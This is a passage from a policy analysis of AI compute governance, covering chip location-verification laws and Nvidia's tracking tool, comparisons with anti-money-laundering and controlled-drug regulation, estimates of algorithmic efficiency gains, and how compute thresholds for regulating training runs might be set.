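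A yes-or-no answer protects the owner better than a log but gives investigators less evidence. If a chip wrongly reports that it is in Malaysia, investigators have no record of when the answer became false. As a compromise, the owner could keep the detailed log and publish a hash of it. Investigators with legal grounds could later demand the log and use the hash to check that nobody had changed it. As with the inspection of inference traffic, this protects the owner only if the law limits what investigators can demand.

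Publishing the firmware helps with almost any of these designs, because outside experts can see what it collects. They still need to confirm that the chip is running the published version, which attestation can help with, and that the manufacturer has not added something to the silicon. To check the silicon, engineers would have to take sample chips apart and compare them with the published design, which is slow and destroys the samples.

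### What Congress and Nvidia are doing

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House version passed the Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga.

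In July congressional leaders moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it has not yet.

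It requires less than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three permitted methods: facility inspections, company attestations and pings. These attestations are written assurances from a company, not cryptographic statements from a chip. An exporter could therefore comply without adding anything to its hardware, but CSET's analysis suggests a weak method would catch few smugglers.

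The chip industry has disagreed about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who has designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

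Nvidia has since moved towards doing this voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a free tool called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia describes the tool as a secure way to verify the location and identity of its products, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The tool also monitors the health of the machines and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with the chips. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

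The requirement seems to fit cases like Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company some of whose chips were not found at its known sites. It would be less useful against a shell company that bought servers and never claimed to be a cloud company. Fleet Intelligence currently monitors more than 100,000 chips, probably no more than about 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, so Nvidia would still have to install it much more widely. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips.

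Fleet Intelligence also collects more data than a location check needs, because Nvidia designed it to help customers run their data centres. It therefore raises the same privacy problem as detailed measurements by cloud companies. Nvidia could reduce the risk by adding a separate compliance mode that sends only identity, location and the result of the tampering check. Faisal reports that the US government could use the tool's data in audits, so the amount it collects matters to foreign customers.

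### Is it a back door?

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for someone other than the owner to access or control it. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence that the H20 had back doors.

Nvidia denied it. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Reber argued that a shutdown feature in the hardware would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit, and cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption to which officials would hold spare keys. Reber accepted that phones can be found or wiped remotely, but said these features were optional software under the user's control.

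A location ping can meet most of this objection because the chip only has to reply to a signal, not accept commands. If the software is open, the buyer can confirm this. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, cites a clause saying that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. Part of the objection remains, since any added software can contain mistakes that hackers might use. Pings would also give a foreign government some information about its rival's computers, although for a chip legally sold to a company in Shanghai they would add little to the sales record.

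Attestation also leaves the owner in control of the machine. But it requires trust in the manufacturer, which issues the certificates, and a Chinese ministry may not want to rely on an American company for them.

Time-limited licences can work without letting anybody read the owner's data, but the licensing body can still shut down a fleet of chips by not renewing their licences. A hacker who disabled the licensing system could do the same. For a hospital that relies on the chips, an expired licence would have much the same effect as a shutdown command. Designers can reduce this risk with longer licences, several independent licensing bodies, or chips that slow down instead of stopping when a licence expires, but each of these changes also gives a rule-breaker more time or more ways around the limit.

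Foster has favoured this stronger approach for some time. Reuters reported on an earlier plan to stop chips from booting without a proper export licence, and Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Such a law would do what the Chip Security Act rules out. Buyers can reasonably worry that a tracking system could later become a kill switch, even if the current bill is harmless in that respect.

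The effect of the flexible design depends on who must approve changes to its rules. If the owner has to approve every change, a foreign government can't add a shutdown later, but the owner could also refuse an update that closed a loophole. Requiring several governments to sign each update would avoid giving one of them sole control, and the choice of who holds the signing keys would then matter at least as much as the engineering.

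Fleet Intelligence is open-source software from Nvidia, so it isn't the hardware back door that Reber described. However, foreign neoclouds must now use it. A provider in Malaysia can read the code to see what the tool sends to Nvidia, but can't tell from it what Nvidia or the US government does with the data afterwards.

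## What does anti-money-laundering law show about the spread of monitoring?

Banks have been sending the US government information about their customers for more than fifty years. The proposed checks on cloud customers copy part of that system, so its history gives some idea of how the checks might grow. The banking rules first covered large cash payments and secret foreign accounts. They now require banks to identify everyone who opens an account and to report customers who behave suspiciously.

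### From large cash payments to every account

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, after hearings about organised crime, insider trading and powerful people who hid money abroad. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) explains that the Act required banks to keep records that investigators could later request, and to report large cash transactions automatically. Congress left the details to the Treasury, which set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?* notes that this was more than a typical American household then earned in a year. The current form for reporting these transactions requires the customer's name, address, Social Security number and occupation.

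The threshold is still $10,000, which now buys roughly what $1,250 bought in 1970, going by the conversion in McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025). *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, calculates that a threshold adjusted for inflation since 1972 would have reached $72,880 by 2023. The adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014.

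Banks and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Bank Secrecy Act and lost. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, did not protect a customer's bank records, because they were the bank's business records. The system still rests on the rulings of that period, although investigators can now learn far more from a person's payments. A court might treat a cloud company's billing records the same way, so its customers would be unwise to rely on the Constitution to keep those records private.

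Criminals soon learned to split large sums into smaller deposits. Congress banned the practice in 1986, and a year later the Treasury told banks to add up each customer's cash transactions over a day. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury require suspicious activity reports as well. A bank files these based on its own judgment of what a customer is doing, and it is not allowed to tell the customer.

Criminals could also avoid banks, so the duties spread to other businesses. A 1994 law made currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar "money services businesses" register with the Treasury. The rules later reached cryptocurrency firms and antique dealers.

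The biggest change came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the PATRIOT Act required banks to check the identity of anyone opening an account, however little money was involved. Banks had strongly opposed duties like this, but Judge and Kashyap write that after the attacks the duties took effect "without meaningful resistance". The records mostly stay with the bank until investigators ask for them, but they cover nearly every adult with an account.

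Reports to the government have multiplied. Banks and other businesses filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, 280,000 in 2002 and 1.7 million in 2014. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects them, and its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.8 million, along with 21.5 million cash reports. Together, some 335,000 registered institutions and other filers sent about 72,000 reports a day. The totals don't show how many people the database covers, because about 60 per cent of cash reports involve businesses and many concern the same shops and petrol stations.

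### What the reports achieve

Officials from 464 agencies can search the database. They and the agencies that have built the data into their own systems ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. FinCEN links the reports to 5,957 FBI arrests that year.

Those numbers don't show how many of the arrests depended on a report. In 88.6 per cent of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7 per cent of the cases started from one. The lower figure is a better guide to how often the system uncovers crimes that the IRS was not already investigating. With 26 million new reports a year, many suspects will appear in the database even if investigators found them another way. A report can still help in an existing case, for instance by revealing an unknown account.

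Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports between 2014 and 2023, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's main portal. Nearly all the agencies it surveyed still considered the reports important. GAO concluded that FinCEN could collect far fewer without making them less useful to law enforcement.

The best-known estimate of the results of anti-money-laundering law comes from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Pol calculates that authorities worldwide intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 per cent. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, over a hundred times as much as the authorities recover.

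Both figures are rough. Nobody can count criminal income directly, and Pol (2020) concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings "cannot be definitive". Judge and Kashyap cite a United Nations estimate of 0.2 per cent and a Europol estimate of 1.1 per cent. They add that costs are hard to isolate because banks do anti-money-laundering work alongside other compliance work.

Judge and Kashyap have a more basic objection to measuring the system by seizures. If the rules deterred most criminals from using banks, the authorities would have little money to seize, and a good system would look like a failure. The rules also help investigators convict people and governments enforce sanctions. Judge and Kashyap conclude that the system is clearly better than nothing but falls far short of what it could achieve.

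Pol's figure does seem too uncertain to measure the system's overall value, but even the Europol figure is very low. A system that misses 99 per cent of criminal money can still be worth having, because each conviction does some good, but a limit on dangerous training runs would be nearly useless if it missed 99 per cent of them.

### Cuts and a new expansion

Judge and Kashyap call the history of anti-money-laundering rules "a largely one-way ratchet", but the Treasury has recently reversed one major expansion. A law Congress passed in 2021 required companies to tell FinCEN who really owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* adds that FinCEN will delete the information it already holds on Americans. Some foreign companies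 must still report their foreign owners. Several states have sued to restore the requirement, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

The change shows that a government can give up data it has collected. But the Treasury may have cut the wrong part of the system, because it removed ownership records and kept the cash reports that investigators rarely open. In 2016, international assessors had named the lack of reliable ownership records as a major American weakness, because criminals can hide behind shell companies.

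The US government may also reduce the number of cash reports. A Senate bill from October 2025 would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025), and the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) has similar terms. Even $30,000 is less than half of what the 1972 threshold would be worth today. In July 2026, FinCEN's director told lawmakers that Treasury leaders were discussing the thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that higher thresholds were under consideration (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

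In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve also dropped a six-year-old plan to make banks keep records of some cross-border transfers above $250. The threshold stays at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

Over the same period, FinCEN expanded monitoring near the Mexican border. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200, about $25 in 1970 dollars. More than a million people live in those areas. FinCEN used a power that Congress created in 1988 to catch launderers who kept their transactions below $10,000. The Treasury had said in 1989 that it would send such orders confidentially to selected institutions.

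The Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026) describes the effect on a small San Diego business that cashes cheques and transfers money. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, but the order applied to at least 99 per cent of its business. The owner estimated that the reports would take 14 to 17 hours a day. In the week the order was in force, the business lost about half or more of the customers the owner explained the order to. Some worried that they would end up on a list of criminals, and a competitor outside the area the order covered was five minutes' drive away.

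In July 2026 the 9th Circuit upheld an injunction that blocks FinCEN's cash transaction reporting order in the San Diego area. It found that FinCEN had probably broken the law by not consulting the public and by ignoring the cost to businesses. The court did not decide whether the order was an unreasonable search. The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) points out that the court also didn't address customers' rights.

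FinCEN has kept a narrower version of the policy. It reissued the order in September 2026 with a $1,000 threshold for parts of Texas and New Mexico. The order runs until March 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

### Would compute rules spread in the same way?

A fixed threshold would widen compute oversight much faster than it widened financial reporting. According to Alexander's essay on chip regulation, the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate it falls to an eighth in about six years, whereas inflation took more than half a century to reduce the dollar's value that much. The table assumes that chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed, that an H100 rents for $2 an hour today and that rental prices follow the same trend.

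| Training run | Cost today | Cost in six years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval under Scher and colleagues' plan) | $14,000 | $1,600 |
| 10^24 FLOP (their ban) | $1.4 million | $160,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | $14 million | $1.6 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | $140 million | $16 million |

Training runs at the EU and California thresholds would still cost far more than a hobbyist could afford, though many more companies could pay for them. The lowest threshold would cover training runs that cost about as much as a laptop.

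Raising the threshold with inflation is the remedy for cash reports, but compute has no equally simple one. Lawmakers could raise a compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, but better algorithms also allow a training run of 10^25 FLOP to produce a more capable model, which is a reason to lower it. To adjust the threshold automatically, lawmakers would have to choose between covering the same number of developers and covering the same level of danger. They could instead make each threshold expire after two or three years unless renewed.

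Penalties can also lead businesses to collect and report more than the law requires. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal 2025, and the PATRIOT Act strengthened the legal protection for institutions that file suspicious activity reports. A bank therefore risks much more by missing a criminal than by reporting an innocent customer. Banks are allowed to skip cash reports for some trusted business customers, but larger banks told GAO that using these exemptions took more time and carried more legal risk than filing. Some banks record who makes each cash transaction, however small, in case one person's transactions add up to $10,000 in a day. Judge and Kashyap caution that more fraud and better detection may also explain part of the growth in suspicious activity reports.

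Cloud companies would face the same incentive under any rule that asked them to report suspicious customers. A data centre that might lose its supply of American chips would probably report every doubtful case. A duty to report only customers who use more than a set number of FLOP would leave less to the provider's judgement. According to Morrison Foerster, American bank regulators have proposed to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and overlook isolated mistakes, and a compute law could do the same from the start.

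Governments also tend to find new uses for data they already have. Officials have used the financial reports against tax evaders, drug dealers, terrorists and, more recently, Russians under sanctions. During the 1990s, prosecutors often added money-laundering charges to minor drug cases, which led to much longer sentences. Data can also leak, as more than 2,500 FinCEN documents did in 2020.

A register of chips would be valuable to tax collectors, trade negotiators and military planners, but would contain little about private individuals. The home addresses and identity documents that cloud customers submit are more sensitive. The law could require providers to delete them after a fixed period and forbid officials from using them for unrelated investigations. Not collecting them from small customers would be safer still.

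Evasion creates pressure to extend rules to more businesses, as it did when criminals moved from banks to currency exchanges. If large cloud companies checked their customers, some developers would switch to resellers and smaller clouds, and regulators would want to cover those as well. This expansion has a limit if developers need thousands of connected AI chips, because few places can supply them. The limit weakens if developers can get the same result with a few chips in each of many places.

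A crisis could overcome any remaining opposition. Banks' objections to identity checks had little effect after September 2001, and cloud companies' objections might have just as little after a disaster involving AI. Officials could model new rules on the 2024 proposal, which would have made providers track the identities of all their customers. They may not wait for a new law or a public consultation. FinCEN lowered the cash threshold near the border by order, though the Ninth Circuit later found that it had probably acted illegally. November's export rule on remote access took effect two months before public comments close.

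Compute monitoring differs from anti-money-laundering law mainly in who needs the thing being monitored. Nearly every adult needs a bank account, so a rule that covered all accounts was bound to cover almost everyone. Few people will ever rent 760 H100s, the level at which November's rule applies. If the threshold stayed there, the rules could expand several times over without affecting most people, even if providers reported every customer who reached it.

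That protection would disappear if governments started monitoring the use of AI models. Around a billion people have accounts with OpenAI, and those accounts resemble bank accounts much more than large clusters do. An identity check on every chatbot user would affect about as much of the population as the PATRIOT Act did.

### Are controlled drugs a better comparison?

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares Plan A's rules with those for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that produce these medicines and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and accept inspections. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Alexander admits that the rules are very burdensome for doctors and patients, who face extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But he argues that the rules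 have not turned the country into a panopticon, and that chip factories would be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

Pill distribution is a better comparison than banking for factories and data centres. Chips and pills are both physical goods that pass through a limited number of registered businesses, and inspectors can compare what each business bought with what it has left.

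It is less reassuring about individuals, because the drug rules affect patients as well as pharmacies. Alexander mentions that pharmacies must enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The database therefore records which named patients take which controlled medicines, without any suspicion of wrongdoing. It may well help doctors spot dangerous prescriptions, but it is still mass surveillance as defined here. Alexander's claim that "most people who weren't Xanax factories weren't affected in any way" overlooks these patients.

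Alexander also argues that critics of chip registers already accept much closer monitoring by their banks, which know what they spend on a sandwich. The critics may be inconsistent, but the banking rules took three decades to reach every new account, so people's acceptance of those rules today is weak evidence that chip rules would stay narrow.

Plan A has less need than drug regulators do to follow its product to the final user. A patient takes a pill home and may misuse or sell it, and afterwards nothing is left to inspect. An AI chip stays in a data centre for years, so inspectors can return to the same machine without learning who has used it. The case for a database like the pharmacies' would be stronger if governments decided that the main danger was what people ask AI models to do. AI companies would then be in the position of pharmacies, and might have to record each user's requests.

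## How fast do better algorithms lower the compute needed?

Cheaper chips bring more companies above a fixed compute threshold each year, while better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises as researchers improve model design, training methods and data.

The cost of matching GPT-2, an early language model, fell about 600-fold in seven years. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 Google chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By early 2026 a developer could match its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, by renting a server with eight H100s for three hours. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the fall might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning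 algorithms and 2.5 from using the chips more fully. If this guess is right, only the data and the learning algorithms reduced the number of FLOP needed, by about 40-fold, or a factor of 1.7 a year.

### How long does a fixed threshold last?

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take this much after t years:

compute needed = C ÷ g^t

Suppose a capability now takes 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), it reaches 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of that threshold, after about 4.2 years. If g is 1.5, the same fall takes about 11.4 years.

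The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute needed, because a dollar also buys more computing each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run increase at about 1.5 times a year, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.3 for recent AI hardware. If computing per dollar grows 1.4 times a year, the cost falls by a factor of 1.4 × g each year. If g is 3, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $450,000 in four years.

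| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until the cost falls a hundredfold | Years until 16 H100s could do the training within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 15 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The last column matters because Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two problems caused by rising efficiency. First, a developer in a monitored data centre may be able to train a dangerous model without reaching the threshold, so governments have to lower it. Later, groups with small, unmonitored clusters may be able to train one too. Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

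### What is g?

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, which later writers usually round to 3.

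Anson Ho, the study's lead author, describes the weaknesses of such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). One method is to choose a level of capability and plot, over time, the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. But few models have both a comparable test score and a reliable compute estimate, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, it would rise by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

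The other approach is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, as the 2024 study did. It assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that correcting this assumption could change the estimated growth rate a great deal, perhaps cutting it to a ninth of the original.

Ho's best guess is now that g is about 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though Ho suggests the answer might vary from day to day. Unlike the 2024 study, this estimate includes gains from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training, for instance by teaching it to reason at length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of 2 to 6.

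Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A frontier laboratory wants to know how much further better methods will take it, while a regulator usually wants to know how soon others will catch up with an existing model. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft agreement to ban large training runs, used models released between 2023 and 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The median estimate was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

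The estimates ranged widely by level of capability, with the compute needed falling by a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable, but expected the compute needed for one score to fall about 13-fold over the following year. Scher also compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released seven and a half months apart. The later model used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it reasoned at length before answering, so Alibaba had partly replaced training compute with compute during use.

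Some of this catching up depends on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation works only after somebody has trained the larger model. A rule that stopped the first dangerous model from being built would therefore also slow the developers trying to catch up, and recent catch-up rates may overstate how quickly they could build such a model without a larger one to learn from.

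### Do small developers get the same gains?

The formula above assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without improvements made since 2012. Most of the improvements made little difference. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study over the same period.

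The biggest single improvement was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage grew with scale. Epoch AI reads the experiments as showing that a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The second improvement of this kind came in 2022, when developers learned they had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. This mistake wasted little compute in small training runs, but the waste became large as runs grew.

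Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of about 3,400-fold. These two changes accounted for 88 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares much larger models, had too little data to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale.

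If the finding holds, developers got much of their measured progress by applying a few old inventions to ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that grow every year but keep the same design. Compared with LSTMs, each year's model would look 63 per cent more efficient than the last. Someone who stayed at 10^16 FLOP might have gained only 20-fold from better algorithms in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

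A later experiment also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the published training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data alone gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and the experiment did not cover post-training or data written by other AI models.

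These results are only mildly reassuring, because the runs were tiny. At 40 per cent of peak speed, one H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in 25 seconds and 10^19 in seven hours. A group of concern to a government might have 10^24 FLOP, about a hundred times the typical 2023 compute budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. It would get nearly all the benefit of the Transformer and miss only future inventions that help at larger scales, such as 10^27 FLOP. Public datasets are also free to download, and Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones.

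A cap on compute might also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some ideas look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers without large clusters may never discover how good they are. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit could push researchers to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Both effects are plausible, and past trends can't show which would be stronger because they come from a period when the leading developers could keep buying more compute.

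### Who gains from efficiency?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer, including those already ahead, can build something better with the same money.

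Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual all benefit equally from better methods. The large company reaches a new capability first, then the smaller company, then the individual, by which time the large company has moved on to more advanced capabilities. If the large company spends 100 times as much as the smaller one, its lead is the time it takes for the cost of a given capability to fall a hundredfold. In the table above, that is 3.2 years if g is 3 and 1.7 years if g is 10.

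Large developers can extend this lead by spending more each year and keeping their discoveries secret. The lead disappears at once if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it.

Whether a lead protects anyone depends on how the capability is used. In cybersecurity, a company with the best model can look for software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. It can also run many more copies of its model than an attacker could. But the lead helps only if the people who run the software install the fixes in time, so a hospital with ten-year-old computers may get little benefit from a three-year lead.

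In biology the attacker may have a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent someone designed with a weaker one. A lead also stops helping once performance on a task reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so using much more compute now gives almost no advantage. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, latecomers will eventually be as dangerous as the leaders, and safety will depend on how well people can defend against that harm.

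Overseeing the largest developers is useful in either case, because they will probably be the first to discover most of the dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues want these developers to test for such capabilities and warn governments, which could then prepare before the capabilities spread more widely. Where defence is difficult, they recommend that governments work out early how to restrict the capability's spread.

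### Is compute a good measure of danger?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), her main objection is that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. A threshold also ignores what people can get out of a model after training.

There is good evidence for the first objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Specialised models can need far less. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as the language model GPT-3. They warn that similar tools could help somebody develop a biological weapon. Every threshold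 in force for general-purpose models is far above 10^20 FLOP.

Developers can also stay below a threshold deliberately. Ansari cites four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when running a model. The first two build on earlier training, so a regulator would have to add up the compute behind all the parts to find the total.

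Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as an initial filter, much as the Institute for Law & AI did in its advice to California. Kumar and Manning explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and potential risks, so regulators can use it to identify which general-purpose models deserve closer examination.

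This defence works well for rules that require reporting or testing. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer does some paperwork and evaluators find nothing alarming. Dangerous models that fall below the threshold are a bigger problem, because a regulator has to find out about them some other way.

Heim and Koessler's argument is a much weaker defence of a ban. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, a developer could not get a run above 10^24 FLOP allowed by showing that the resulting model would be harmless, and a run below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Both decisions would be based on compute alone, which is more than that argument can support.

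### Should the threshold move?

Kumar and Manning's central forecast is that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, will rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306). They forecast that the number above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP will rise from none to 81 over the same period (45 to 148). They assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would divide their training compute among large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

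When applied to 2020–2023, the method produced intervals that contained the actual numbers of models. But it relies on a database of notable models, so it probably undercounts, especially further from the frontier. The number of regulated companies will be smaller than the number of models, since one company may release several.

One response is to raise the threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended that the EU move to 10^26 FLOP and review the figure periodically. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a workload that a small regulator could plan for.

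Building a more powerful model does not make an existing capability safer. The table shows three ways to set a threshold for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, assuming that g is 3 and that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year.

| How the regulator sets the threshold | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Raise it with the largest training runs | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^28 |
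| Lower it with the compute needed for the capability | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

After four years, a developer could reach the capability with about 1/80 of the compute the fixed threshold allows, or 1/20,000 of what the rising threshold allows. The falling threshold would still cover that run, which would cost about $450,000. It would also cover every other run of that size, including many by companies and universities with no interest in the dangerous capability. After eight years, the falling threshold would be 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in four weeks.

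Kumar and Manning also suggest exemptions and lighter duties for less risky models, which would reduce the burden. But a regulator can impose duties only on developers it knows about, and dishonest developers won't come forward. To enforce a low threshold, a government needs to track small clusters as well as large ones.

Governments could instead slow the growth of efficiency by restricting research, as Scher and colleagues' agreement would. Barnett thinks they would probably need to do this to hold AI back for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so governments would have to start early.

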